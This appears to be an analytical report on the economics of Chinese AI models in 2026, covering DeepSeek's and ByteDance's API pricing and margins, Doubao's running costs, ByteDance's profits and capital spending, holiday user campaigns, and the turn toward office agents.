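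Agents benefit most from this. In the earlier example of an agent exchanging a jacket, 4,200 of the 6,000 input tokens repeated text the model had already processed. ByteDance's Doubao 2.1 Pro costs 6 yuan per million tokens of new input and 1.2 yuan per million for repeated input, so the input for the exchange costs about 0.016 yuan instead of 0.036.

The cache takes up scarce memory, so making it smaller saves money too. DeepSeek (2026) says V4.1-Flash's cache needs a quarter as much fast memory and an eighth as much disk space as the previous generation's. The model also uses only 8 billion of its 552 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, for each input token and 16 billion for each output token. An engineer told Global Times that the earlier V4 models already needed only 27% as much computing as the generation before them.

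Providers also earn more when their chips are busy all day. A chip costs its owner almost as much at night as during the day, so selling night-time use at half price is better than leaving the chip idle. A company that needs 100,000 product descriptions translated by Friday can run the job overnight, which frees chips during the day for customers who are waiting for an answer. DeepSeek gave a similar reason for its peak surcharge, saying it would distribute resources better and make the service more stable.

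Cheaper computing allowed companies to cut prices, and competition for customers made the cuts hard to avoid. Jiang reports that Bank of America analysts saw only small differences in ability between the main Chinese models. When two models do a job equally well, many customers will choose the cheaper one, and those who build their software around it may stay. Even a company short of machines may cut its prices, because customers it loses now could be hard to win back.

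Raising prices discourages the least valuable uses of scarce machines and protects margins. DeepSeek also needed to impress investors, since it was seeking 50 billion yuan in new funding and preparing to list its shares. Its annualised revenue more than doubled within a few months, helped by the August price increase, according to The Information's *DeepSeek's Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. The increase didn't drive away most of its customers.

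### DeepSeek's ten-month rule

Zhou describes two ways of setting prices. A company can start from its costs and add the profit it wants, as DeepSeek and Xiaomi tend to do. Most other developers start from the market. They measure what a new model costs to run, compare its test results and prices with those of its rivals, and decide which price range it belongs in.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that the company wants to price its API so that the machines serving it pay for themselves in ten months, and that he saw no need to charge more.

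Suppose a server costs 600,000 yuan. To repay that in ten months, it has to bring in 60,000 yuan a month. If DeepSeek expects the server to last five years, it spreads the cost over 60 months, or 10,000 yuan a month. Gross profit is then 50,000 yuan a month on revenue of 60,000, a gross margin of 83.3%.

The Information's *DeepSeek's Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* is the original source for DeepSeek's results for the first seven months of 2026. 张's *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%* reports that the gross margin on API sales in that period was 82.9%. The match is close, but it doesn't prove that DeepSeek follows the rule exactly. The calculation leaves out electricity, networks and maintenance, and the result depends heavily on how long the machines last. If they become obsolete after three years, the rule gives a margin of 1 − 10/36, or 72%.

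The 82.9% is good evidence that the May cut didn't force DeepSeek to sell at a loss. DeepSeek's revenue from January to July was about $71 million, but by July it was coming in at a rate of $400–500 million a year, or about $33–42 million a month, so much of the seven months' revenue must have come after the cut. DeepSeek's API prices as a whole can't have been close to the cost of the electricity it used, although an industry insider told Global Times in June that they were. The claim may have been true of repeated input, which cost as little as 0.02 yuan per million tokens.

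The ten-month rule doesn't explain the August increase. For an agent that uses mostly repeated input, V4-Pro became almost twice as expensive off-peak and nearly four times as expensive at peak times. If costs and usage had stayed the same, a margin of 83% would have risen above 90%, well beyond what the rule requires. DeepSeek had probably begun to charge what customers would pay for scarce capacity, though the new version of V4-Pro may also have cost more to run.

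A later disclosure also points to high margins. In October, DeepSeek said V4.1-Flash brought in $38 per hour for each graphics chip at off-peak prices. An investment researcher known as Zephyr estimated a margin of 84% to 96%, assuming each chip costs $1.50 to $6 an hour, according to 龙 in *DeepSeek开源推理框架，社媒测算推理毛利率或超95%*. The estimate includes only the cost of the chip, so the true margin must be lower.

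High margins on API sales haven't made DeepSeek profitable. Its overall gross margin was 44.6%, probably because it also runs a free chatbot. It lost 715 million yuan in the seven months and spent about 11 billion yuan on computing, more than twenty times its revenue. Much of that spending will serve future customers and models, and the API margin doesn't include the cost of developing those models.

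Moonshot took the other approach to pricing with Kimi K3, charging $15 per million output tokens, compared with $3.96 for V4-Pro at DeepSeek's August peak. Customers are paying partly for K3's position among the best Chinese models, but it is also expensive to run. In a test by a distributor of Nvidia chips, an eight-chip server handled about 4 million input and 4 million output tokens an hour. At ordinary server rental prices, a million of each would cost almost $18. Moonshot almost certainly pays less than that, but it couldn't match DeepSeek's prices without a model that was much cheaper to run.

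### What happened to ByteDance's text prices?

ByteDance seems to set prices by comparison with its rivals. On 23 June it released Doubao 2.1 Pro, its best text model, and advertised it as costing nearly 80% less to use than Claude Opus 4.6, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型2.1 Pro发布* (2026). 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026) reports that Tan Dai said Volcano Engine wanted to offer better models at lower cost so that companies could afford to use agents widely.

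This is ByteDance's only well-documented move on text prices in 2026. The launch reports compare the new price with Anthropic's, not with the previous Doubao model's, so it is unclear whether customers who upgraded paid more or less. Jiang lists ByteDance among the companies that DeepSeek forced to cut prices, but ByteDance's known cuts in June were the cheaper video model and the Coze rebates.

ByteDance put the average cost of using Doubao 2.1 Pro for programming and agents at 1.96 yuan per million tokens, 张 reports in *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线，Seedance 2.5预计7月初正式上线*. That is much lower than the list prices of 6 and 30 yuan because most of an agent's input is repeated. A mix of 89% repeated input, 10% new input and 1% output gives almost the same average. The last column of the table applies this mix to DeepSeek's models too.

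| Model and date | Repeated input | New input | Output | A million tokens in the agent mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 2.1 Pro, June | 1.2 yuan | 6 yuan | 30 yuan | 1.97 yuan |
| Doubao 2.1 Turbo, June | 0.6 yuan | 3 yuan | 15 yuan | 0.98 yuan |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, June | 0.025 yuan | 3 yuan | 6 yuan | 0.38 yuan |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, August, off-peak | 0.15 yuan | 4.5 yuan | 13.5 yuan | 0.72 yuan |
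| DeepSeek V4-Pro, August, peak | 0.30 yuan | 9 yuan | 27 yuan | 1.44 yuan |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, September, off-peak | 0.02 yuan | 1 yuan | 4 yuan | 0.16 yuan |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, September, peak | 0.04 yuan | 2 yuan | 8 yuan | 0.32 yuan |

In June, Doubao 2.1 Pro cost about five times as much as V4-Pro for this kind of work. DeepSeek's August price increase nearly eliminated the difference during working hours, but the September cut widened it again. Unless ByteDance has lowered its prices since June, Doubao 2.1 Pro costs about six times as much as V4.1-Flash at peak times and twelve times as much at night. Most of the difference comes from repeated input. The models also differ in ability, and a cheaper one may not save money if it fails at the task and someone has to repeat the work.

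ByteDance may not be able to match DeepSeek's prices without losing money. 虎嗅网 estimates that computing for Doubao cost 130–240 million yuan a day in June, or 0.7–1.3 yuan per million tokens at 180 trillion tokens a day. That would leave a gross margin of roughly 30% to 60% on Doubao 2.1 Pro. These figures are rough because the average mixes free chats, paid text and video. But if text costs anywhere near this much, ByteDance would lose money on every request at the price of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash.

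### How much more must a company sell after halving its price?

A company that halves its price has to sell twice as much to earn the same revenue. It has to sell even more to earn the same gross profit, because it also has to pay for the extra computing. The invented example below starts with a price of 10 yuan per million tokens, a cost of 3 yuan and a gross margin of 70%.

| | Price | Cost | Millions of tokens sold | Revenue | Gross profit | Gross margin |
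|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 10 yuan | 3 yuan | 100 | 1,000 yuan | 700 yuan | 70% |
| Price halves, sales stay the same | 5 yuan | 3 yuan | 100 | 500 yuan | 200 yuan | 40% |
| Price halves, sales double | 5 yuan | 3 yuan | 200 | 1,000 yuan | 400 yuan | 40% |
| Price halves, sales grow 3.5 times | 5 yuan | 3 yuan | 350 | 1,750 yuan | 700 yuan | 40% |
| Price and cost halve, sales double | 5 yuan | 1.5 yuan | 200 | 1,000 yuan | 700 yuan | 70% |

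A company with a gross margin of *m* that cuts its price by a fraction *d* has to sell *m*/(*m* − *d*) times as much to earn the same gross profit. A 50% cut requires 2.25 times the volume at a 90% margin and six times the volume at a 60% margin. At a margin of 50% or less, extra volume can't make up for that cut unless costs fall too.

Demand was growing fast enough to make up for some large price cuts. China used about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, nearly four times as many as in December. Use of ByteDance's Doubao models had grown more than tenfold in a year, doubling in less than four months on average. But part of this growth would have happened without price cuts, and free users account for much of ByteDance's token use. A company short of machines may also be unable to serve 3.5 times as many requests. Cheaper computing helps because it lowers the cost of each token and lets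 the same machines produce more.

### Were the cuts sustainable?

Calloway argues that investors had been subsidising cheap AI and that the price rises in October marked the end of those subsidies. The analysts in Global Times say prices fell mainly because technology had made models cheaper to run.

DeepSeek's results support the analysts. Its API margin stayed high after the May price cut, and its September cut came with a model that needs less memory. The largest September reduction, 60%, was on repeated input, where a smaller cache should save the most.

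Other cuts are harder to explain by lower costs. Xiaomi cut the prices of models it was already selling by up to 99%, and their running costs can't have fallen that much overnight. Either the old prices were far above cost or Xiaomi was willing to lose money to attract developers. MiniMax had less room for cuts, with a gross margin of only 25.4% in 2025, according to the audited accounts that 虎嗅 cites. If its models had the same margin as the whole company, it would have had to reduce its unit costs by a third to break even at half the price.

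ByteDance had less to lose from cutting text prices than these companies. Halving the prices of its language models without gaining any sales would have cost it at most half of the 180 million yuan a month that IDC's data imply, or about 4% of its AI revenue in July. The share may be somewhat higher, because Doubao 2.1 probably increased text sales after June and IDC leaves out customers abroad.

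Seedance matters much more, and ByteDance protected its margin there by adding a cheaper model, Mini, instead of cutting the price of the standard one. ByteDance could still lose revenue and margin if customers switch to Mini. Suppose a studio spends 100,000 yuan a month on the standard version, which costs ByteDance 30,000 yuan to run. If the studio moves 40% of its clips to Mini at half the price, its spending falls to 80,000 yuan. ByteDance's margin stays at 70% if Mini also costs half as much to run, but falls to 62.5% if it costs the same. Mini may also bring in new business, such as rough drafts from studios and work from small advertisers that couldn't afford the standard version.

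The pressure on ByteDance will grow if text becomes as important as Tan hopes. iXBT reports that Bank of America's analysts expect basic model use to become a commodity, and that only models that are better at reasoning, long documents or agent tasks will still command high prices. ByteDance started late in programming, where it has to compete with a company that can charge a fraction of ByteDance's price and still make a high gross margin.

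## Does ByteDance make a profit on AI?

ByteDance probably makes a gross profit on the models it sells to businesses, but it loses money on the Doubao app. Its AI sales are far too small to pay for the data centres it is building, so revenue from advertising and shopping on Douyin and TikTok has to cover the rest. The available cost figures are leaks or outside estimates.

### Do paid requests cover their running costs?

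ByteDance almost certainly makes a profit on video requests. *字节豆包日收入不足百万，Seedance毛利率达70%* (高 and 陈, 2026), a LatePost article, reports a gross margin of 70% for Seedance, which means ByteDance spends about 3 yuan on servers and computing for every 10 yuan that customers spend through the API. Profit on text requests is less certain, because any margin for Doubao 2.1 Pro depends on a rough guess at its computing costs.

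Margins also depend on how quickly ByteDance writes off its chips. The company mostly buys its own chips and builds its own data centres, so its main cost is depreciation, the part of a machine's price that it charges to each year of use. 虎嗅网 reports that a breakdown of Doubao's running costs that circulated on CSDN, a website for programmers, put depreciation at 58% and electricity at 29%. If depreciation is also 58% of Seedance's costs and ByteDance spreads the price of a chip over five years, it makes up 1.74 of the 3 yuan. If ByteDance spread the price over three years instead, depreciation would rise to 2.90 yuan and the gross margin would fall from 70% to 58%. ByteDance hasn't said which period it uses.

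Gross margin excludes the cost of developing the model. An industry insider estimated from Seedance 2.0's size that one complete training run cost several hundred million yuan. If Seedance earns 1 billion yuan a month at a 70% margin, its gross profit would cover that cost within weeks. Tan Dai said in June that all the Seedance revenue figures in circulation were too high, according to DoNews' *2亿人用不活一个豆包* (2026). Even at half the reported revenue, covering the cost of the run would take no more than about three months, though failed experiments, salaries and data would add to the total.

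The cost of training text models is harder to recover. The same insider thought it could be three to five times as high overall, because developers release more versions and train them for longer. If Seedance cost 300 million yuan to train, a text model would cost 0.9 to 1.5 billion. IDC's data imply that Volcano Engine earned at most 180 million yuan a month from language models in China in the first half of 2026. At a 50% margin, that revenue would take 10 to 17 months to cover the training cost. ByteDance released Doubao 2.0 eight months after Doubao 1.6, and Doubao 2.1 four months after that. Sales to other companies therefore probably didn't cover the training cost, although the same models also run the Doubao app.

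OpenAI has a similar problem on a larger scale. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimates that OpenAI took in $6 billion from August to December 2025 and spent $4 billion on the computing needed to run its models. That left $2 billion for other running costs and developing new models.

### Why does a chatbot's cost rise with use?

Douyin stores a popular video and sends copies to everyone who watches it. Another view takes up a little network capacity, and the viewer may see another advertisement. Doubao has to compute a new answer to each question on expensive chips, so if people ask twice as many questions, ByteDance needs roughly twice as much computing.

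A large AI service can lower its cost per token by keeping its chips busier and reusing stored results, so 虎嗅网 goes too far in concluding that AI services save nothing by growing. But the total bill still rises with use, and it rises faster when people use more demanding features, so Doubao can become more expensive to run even without new users. 高 and 陈 report that a typical user's 15 to 20 minutes of text chat a day costs only a few fen (hundredths of a yuan). Step-by-step reasoning, image recognition and voice or video calls need several times to dozens of times as much computing.

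Its revenue doesn't rise in the same way. Wang Xiaojie, a professor at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told 虎嗅网 that advertisements are hard to fit into AI answers because users may think someone has "poisoned" the answers. Shopping commissions bring in little too, because people buy only about 10 million yuan of goods a day through Doubao. At the same commission rate, sales would have to grow more than thirtyfold to earn 30 million yuan a day in commissions.

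### How many subscribers would pay for Doubao?

高 and 陈 estimate that the app cost "tens of millions" of yuan a day to run in May 2026. They inferred this from Volcano Engine's public prices, the gross margin on Doubao's models and how people use the app. The estimate depends on the margin. If a day's use would sell for 60 million yuan at public prices, it costs ByteDance 30 million at a 50% margin but 18 million at 70%. The estimate excludes the cost of the computing centres that ByteDance built for training.

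If the app costs 30 million yuan a day, which is within the reported range, it costs 900 million yuan over a 30-day month. About 13 million subscribers paying 68 yuan a month would cover that cost, or 3.5% of Doubao's 382 million monthly users.

| Assumed cost per day | Subscribers needed at 68 yuan a month | Share of monthly users |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million yuan | 8.8 million | 2.3% |
| 30 million yuan | 13.2 million | 3.5% |
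| 50 million yuan | 22.1 million | 5.8% |
| 90 million yuan | 39.7 million | 10.4% |

高 and 陈 also write that Seedance's revenue of just over 1 billion yuan a month roughly offsets Doubao's computing cost, which supports an estimate of around 30 million yuan a day for that cost. But Seedance costs money to run too, so its gross profit would be about 700 million yuan a month, leaving about 200 million of Doubao's monthly costs uncovered.

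ByteDance would probably need more than 13 million subscribers. Someone who pays 688 yuan for a year brings in only 57 yuan a month. Subscribers also use more computing, since the cheapest plan includes at least five times the free allowance for office tasks and other advanced functions. If each subscriber used an extra 20 yuan of computing a month, ByteDance would need 18.8 million of them, or 4.9% of users. People on the 200- and 500-yuan plans would reduce that number if they didn't use up their larger allowances.

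It's possible for 3.5% to 5% of users to pay, since about 5% of ChatGPT's users did in 2025. It may be harder for Doubao, though. 虎嗅网 says students and older people make up much of Doubao's audience and have little use for paid office tools. It also says Chinese users are willing to pay an average of 48.3 yuan a month for AI, well below the price of Doubao's cheapest paid plan. ByteDance doesn't plan to make the share of paying users a main target in 2026.

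### Why is a brokerage's estimate so much higher?

In May the Chinese brokerage Guolian Minsheng estimated the cost at 132 to 240 million yuan a day. If that were the cost of the Doubao app alone, 15% to 28% of its users would have to subscribe at 68 yuan to cover it, far more than the 9.8% of Chinese consumers who pay for any form of AI.

The brokerage's estimate probably covers more than the free Doubao app. 虎嗅网 described it in June as the cost of a day of free Doubao service on the cheapest model, but in August as ByteDance's combined daily cost, including the free app. The August description fits the numbers better. At 120 trillion tokens a day, a plausible total for the spring, the two ends of the brokerage's range come to exactly 1.1 and 2 yuan per million tokens. The brokerage may have multiplied all of ByteDance's tokens, including those used by Douyin and paying customers, by a low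 and a high price. If so, its estimate doesn't contradict LatePost's, which covers only the app.

虎嗅网 used the upper end, 240 million yuan a day, to suggest an annual loss of nearly 100 billion yuan. But that daily cost adds up to 88 billion yuan a year, and some of the tokens behind it also earn revenue.

Another estimate puts the cost at 720 million yuan a day, based on 180 trillion tokens at 4 yuan per million. That would be 263 billion yuan a year, nearly as much as ByteDance's reported 2025 profit of $42 billion. A cost that large would have reduced profit much more than it reportedly fell in early 2026.

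### Did AI spending cut ByteDance's profit?

ByteDance probably made a profit on AI in 2026. Reports about 2025 are harder to interpret because they use different measures of profit. All the figures below cover the whole company, including Douyin and TikTok.

| Period | Reported profit | Source | Likely measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Up 27% to $42 billion | The Information, in 董 | Excludes swings in preferred stock and options |
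| 2025 | About $50 billion | Bloomberg | Not stated |
| 2025 | Down more than 70%, to roughly $10 billion | Unnamed source, in Yicai | International accounting standards, all items included |
| First half of 2026 | Down by a single-digit percentage to $20 billion | The Information | Probably the same as its 2025 figure |

Yicai's *ByteDance's Annual Profit Tumbles Over 70% on TikTok Owner's AI Investment* and Yang's *ByteDance profit drops over 70% as AI spending surges* each cite a source that blamed the fall in profit on heavy AI spending in the second half of 2025. But Douyin vice-president Li Liang said the fall came mainly from preferred stock and option costs, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026).

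Preferred stock can have this effect because international accounting standards often treat it as a debt to investors. Suppose a company makes 100 from its business while the value of its preferred stock rises from 500 to 570. It records the increase of 70 as a loss, even though it has paid out no cash, and reports a profit of 30.

Li had an obvious interest in playing down the fall, but AI spending can't easily explain it. A 70% drop from the 2024 profit of $33 billion is about $23 billion. ByteDance's capital expenditure in 2025 was about 150 billion yuan, or $22 billion, but a company doesn't deduct the full price of a chip from profit in the year it buys it. Spread over five years, that spending would reduce 2025 profit by at most $4.4 billion. Salaries and rented computing would add to AI costs, but revenue also grew by 29%, according to 董's *字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta，但受AI投入拖累，利润降至200亿美元*.

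The $50 billion figure probably uses yet another measure. Bloomberg's *TikTok Owner ByteDance on Track for $50 Billion Profit in 2025* (2025) reported that ByteDance had made about $40 billion in the first three quarters. If The Information's full-year total of $42 billion used the same measure, ByteDance's profit would have fallen from around $18 billion or more in the third quarter to only $2 billion in the last, which is unlikely.

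The higher figure also explains the claim that 200 billion yuan of capital expenditure in 2026 equals about 60% of 2025 profit, which implies a profit of 333 billion yuan, or $49 billion. The spending would be 70% of the profit reported by The Information, and about three times the profit after preferred stock and option costs.

The fall in profit in early 2026 is better evidence of pressure from AI. ByteDance's net margin, the share of revenue left as net profit, was 26% in 2023, 21% in 2024 and 16.7% in the first half of 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026). It was still 21% in 2025 if ByteDance made $42 billion on revenue of $200 billion. Net profit fell by a single-digit percentage to $20 billion in the first half of 2026, so it was $20–22 billion a year earlier. If it had grown by 30%, as revenue did, it would have reached $26–29 billion, roughly $6–9 billion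 more than the actual figure.

The Doubao app can account for only a small part of this. At 30 million yuan a day, six months of computing costs $0.8 billion. Training models, hiring researchers and depreciation on new machines probably cost more. ByteDance also faced pressures outside AI. Growth in Douyin's e-commerce business had slowed in late 2025, and the new American venture for TikTok was likely to reduce margins in the short term, as The Standard reported.

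AI sales were too small to offset these costs. At July's pace, a year of AI sales would equal about 2% of ByteDance's 2025 revenue, which TMTPost, citing Bloomberg, puts at about 1.3 trillion yuan. Even if ByteDance kept half of its AI revenue as profit, it would earn $2 billion a year from AI, compared with a group profit of $42 billion.

### What does the capital spending buy?

In December 2025, ByteDance expected to spend 160 billion yuan in 2026, more than half of it on advanced chips, according to a Financial Times report summarised in SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025). By early May, it had raised the plan by at least 25%, to more than 200 billion yuan. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) attributes part of the increase to higher memory prices, so the larger budget won't buy 25% more computing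 power.

Later that month, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that the company was discussing a much higher figure. Asia Tech Review's *ByteDance hikes its AI spending to $70 billion in 2026* put the range at 400 to 500 billion yuan and said spending could reach $100 billion in 2027. That newsletter treats the $70 billion as a commitment, but Bloomberg said only that ByteDance was considering it, so the plan of more than 200 billion yuan is the safer figure. That plan is well above the $19 billion Alibaba spent in 2025 and the $12 billion Tencent spent, but far below the $200 billion Amazon expects to spend in 2026.

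The money pays for data centres as well as chips. ByteDance is expanding abroad with a $25 billion project in Thailand and a $1.2 billion data centre in Finland, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*. The Thai project alone would use most of one year's budget, so ByteDance will presumably spread the cost over several years.

Chip supply limits what ByteDance can do with its budget. Training large models still requires Nvidia chips or Google's equivalent, which are expensive and hard for Chinese companies to obtain. Chinese chips can replace them mainly for running finished models, especially video models. Feng reports that ByteDance is spending a larger share of its budget on Chinese chips to reduce the risk from foreign restrictions and to follow the Chinese government's wishes. More chips wouldn't necessarily reduce losses, though. 高 and 陈 expect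 Doubao to use more computing power if ByteDance can get it.

The Information reported in May that ByteDance is also developing its own chip for running models. Asia Tech Review, citing Bloomberg, says the American chipmaker Qualcomm will help ByteDance develop custom chips for its data centres. It is unclear whether this is the same project. A custom chip can leave out functions that ByteDance doesn't need, which may make each token cheaper. Designing one costs a great deal up front, so it makes sense only for a company that, like ByteDance, has an enormous amount of computing to run on it. But ByteDance's own chips won't soon replace Nvidia's for training.

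### How long can advertising pay for it?

ByteDance can afford the smaller plan. If it earns as much in the second half of 2026 as in the first, its profit for the year will be about $40 billion, compared with planned spending of about $29 billion.

Spending $70 billion would leave a gap of $30 billion. The cash shortfall would be smaller, because profit is calculated after subtracting depreciation on older machines that ByteDance has already paid for. ByteDance also recently took out a bank loan of about $30 billion, its largest ever, which could cover the gap for a year. If it spent $100 billion a year, it would have to borrow much more or earn much more from its existing businesses.

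Depreciation would become a problem later. If ByteDance spent $70 billion every year and wrote everything off over five years, the first year's purchases would add $14 billion to its annual costs, two years' purchases $28 billion, and three years' $42 billion, which is more than its current annual profit. This overstates the burden somewhat, because buildings last much longer than five years and older machines drop out of the accounts. Group revenue growth of 30% a year could also absorb much of the cost. But if growth at Douyin and TikTok slowed, ByteDance could no longer count on them to cover it.

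AI sales don't have to repay all of this spending. GMT Eight's *ByteDance’s Possible $70 Billion AI Capex Plan* (2026) describes it as also supporting advertising and the systems that recommend videos. If better recommendations keep people on Douyin for longer, ByteDance earns the money back through advertisements, which the $4 billion doesn't include. ByteDance hasn't said how it divides its machines between these uses.

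If half of the 200 billion yuan serves the large-model business, it would cost 20 billion yuan a year when spread over five years, almost three-quarters of the July revenue rate. That excludes electricity, salaries and machines bought in earlier years. Half of $70 billion, spread over the same period, would cost $7 billion a year, or 1.75 times the July rate.

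## Why did China's technology groups turn from winning users to selling to businesses?

China's technology groups probably turned to businesses mainly because AI agents could finish work that companies were already paying people to do. The usual explanation is that free chatbots cost too much and the users they attracted didn't stay. In February 2026 four Chinese companies spent more than 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) on holiday promotions for their AI apps, and by the summer the three largest were reorganising around office work. This explanation fits Tencent quite well but ByteDance and Alibaba less well, because Doubao and Qwen later had more users than before the holiday and both companies kept paying to serve them.

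### The holiday campaigns of February 2026

Chinese internet companies traditionally give away money at Lunar New Year in digital red envelopes, named after the paper ones that hold cash gifts. Tencent began on 1 February, offering 1 billion yuan to users of its chatbot Yuanbao. Alibaba followed on 6 February with a 3-billion-yuan promotion for its chatbot Qwen, which gave each user a 25-yuan voucher, enough for a bowl of noodles or a cup of coffee, according to The Information. So many people ordered through Qwen that some takeaway shops became chaotic, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

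ByteDance partnered with the Spring Festival Gala, the state television show that much of China watches on New Year's Eve. Doubao gave viewers 100,000 gifts, including drones and humanoid robots, and cash prizes of up to 8,888 yuan. It answered more than 1.9 billion queries during the show.

Wallstreetcn's *Spring Festival AI Battle Review* (2026) summarises estimates by Morgan Stanley. The last column of the table uses figures that Pan and Goh reported for Reuters from AICPB, a website that tracks Chinese chatbots.

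| App | Estimated cost of the campaign | Daily users before | Peak, Morgan Stanley | Peak, AICPB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | Over 1.5 billion yuan | 84 million | 144.5 million | Over 100 million |
| Qwen | Over 5 billion yuan | 17 million | 73.5 million | 30 million |
| Yuanbao | 1 billion yuan | 7 million | 40.5 million | 50 million |

Baidu spent another 500 million yuan and gained almost nothing. Alibaba's cost is higher than the 3 billion yuan it announced because it kept extending the vouchers. Morgan Stanley assumed that each of about 200 million orders used the full 25 yuan of a voucher. On these figures, Alibaba paid nearly 90 yuan for each daily user it added at the peak, Tencent paid 30 and ByteDance paid 25, though ByteDance's figure covers little more than the prizes.

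The two counts differ widely on Qwen, and they rank it and Yuanbao in opposite orders. A third data company, MoonFox, also put Yuanbao second to Doubao in new users, according to Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance comes out on top in China's Lunar New Year battle* (2026). Doubao's first place is therefore well supported, but the order of Qwen and Yuanbao behind it remains uncertain.

The authorities told the companies to obey the laws on pricing and unfair competition and warned against "excessive competition", according to an AI-generated summary from Caixin Global (2026).

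### How many of the users stayed?

Lv writes that the traffic "faded almost as quickly as it arrived". That description fits Yuanbao, which had lost nearly all its new daily users by early March. Tencent announced 114 million monthly users in mid-February, but QuestMobile counted only 49.8 million in June. Different counting methods may explain some of the gap, though both sources suggest a steep fall.

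Doubao's record contradicts the claim. Its daily users dropped after the gala but settled above their earlier level, and LatePost's figure of 200 million for the first half of the year is well above the peak of 145 million on gala night. The gala may not have caused that later growth. Diandian's *Seedance 2.0 boosted the rapid growth of tofu buns after the festival* (2026), where "tofu buns" is a mistranslation of Doubao, attributes it to the video model ByteDance had added to the app.

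Qwen is harder to judge. By AICPB's count, it still had 22 million daily users on 21 February, almost three-quarters of its peak, and AICPB concluded that it had kept its users best. But the vouchers were valid until 3 March, so many of them may have come back to claim more free drinks. Average daily time per user fell from 6.3 minutes to 3 during the campaign. If the 3-minute average coincided with the peak of 73.5 million users, total time in the app only doubled while the number of users more than quadrupled. Doubao's average fell much less, from 10.2 minutes to 8.7.

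Still, Qwen seems to have kept many of its new users. *China's AI app market* (Zhu, 2026) found that Qwen grew faster than any other leading app between January and March, and QuestMobile counted 167 million monthly users in June, three months after the vouchers expired.

### What did AI cost Tencent and Alibaba?

Five new AI products reduced Tencent's operating profit by 8.8 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, even after counting what they earned. The products were its Hy models, Yuanbao, the programming tool CodeBuddy, and two agents, WorkBuddy and QClaw. Tencent made an operating profit of 75.6 billion yuan, on a measure that leaves out some non-cash and investment items. Lv reports that it would have made 84.4 billion without the five products.

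Alibaba's closest equivalent is its AI Labs and Applications division, which contains its model laboratories, the Qwen app and its office agent. Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) was the first to report the division separately. Alibaba measures its result before interest, tax and certain other charges, so the two companies' figures aren't strictly comparable.

| Quarter of 2026 | Tencent's operating profit | Without new AI products | Difference | Loss at Alibaba's AI division |
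|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 75.6 billion yuan | 84.4 billion | 8.8 billion | Not reported separately |
| April–June | 75.6 billion yuan | About 86 billion | About 10 billion | 13.9 billion |
| July–September | 68.1 billion yuan | 83.3 billion | 15.2 billion | 10.5 billion |

The second-quarter estimate for Tencent is calculated from its third-quarter results, in which profit excluding the new products was 3% lower than in the previous quarter. By then, Xiaowei, an assistant connected to WeChat's shops and mini-programs, had replaced QClaw on Tencent's list of main AI products.

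Developing and running models cost far more than the holiday giveaways, which account for little of these losses. Tencent's 1 billion yuan in red envelopes equals about a ninth of the first-quarter difference. Alibaba's vouchers expired before the April–June quarter began, yet its AI division lost more than four times as much in that quarter as a year earlier.

Alibaba's cloud business gave it a good reason to prefer business customers, making a profit of 5.6 billion yuan in April to June and 8.8 billion in the following quarter. Figures for the later quarter in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) imply that Alibaba's AI Labs and Applications spent about 3.4 yuan for every yuan it took in, down from 5.2 yuan the quarter before.

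### Why agents were easier to put a price on

In March 2026, an agent called OpenClaw, nicknamed the lobster, became a craze in China. Tencent staff installed it for free for visitors outside the company's tower in Shenzhen. OpenClaw was hard to set up and posed security risks, so most people couldn't use it safely. But the craze made people familiar with the idea of an agent, and Tencent used it to promote WorkBuddy.

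周 (2026) argues in *腾讯火力全开，依旧慢了半拍* that the value of a chatbot's answer is hard to measure, but an agent can take over a job such as sorting 100 files of sales data. An employer already knows roughly what that job costs.

Suppose an employee who costs 60 yuan an hour needs five hours to combine the files, for a total of 300 yuan. An agent might use 5 million tokens, which would cost about 10 yuan at ByteDance's average price for agent work. If the employee then spends an hour checking the result, the job costs 70 yuan and the company saves 230. The seller could charge several times as much for the tokens and the customer would still save money. The agent's reliability matters much more to this customer than the price war does. If checking takes four hours, the saving shrinks to 50 yuan, and halving the token price would add only 5 yuan to it.

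Agents also suit charging by use rather than by seat. TMTPost points out that software sold by the seat earns less when a customer needs fewer employees, which a good agent makes possible. WorkBuddy is free for light use, and heavier users buy extra tokens. This can bring in far more per user than any consumer chatbot subscription. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said some users were spending 40,000 yuan a month, according to 东方财富网's *WorkBuddy为何能跑出十倍增长曲线？* (2026).

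American AI labs also offered an encouraging example. TMTPost reports that Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, had higher revenue than OpenAI, even though OpenAI had nearly a billion weekly users and Anthropic only tens of millions.

### How rivals regrouped

Large Chinese technology companies often let several teams build similar products and then back the winner. Alibaba had three competing agents for office work: QoderWork, Wukong and MuleRun. In the summer of 2026 it combined them into Qwen Office (also called QwenWork in English) and put Chen Yusen in charge. Chen had just become chief executive of DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace app and Lark's long-standing competitor, so Qwen Office could reach companies that already used DingTalk for messages and approvals. Qwen Office's second version, released in the autumn, moved from helping individual employees to serving whole teams,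 程 reports.

Tencent moved QClaw, which can operate a computer remotely, into the same structure as WorkBuddy. In August Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, told investors that once the company was sure WorkBuddy was "breaking out", it had shifted resources to it and given some other new AI products a lower priority, according to 华尔街见闻's *WorkBuddy存在感极强* (2026).

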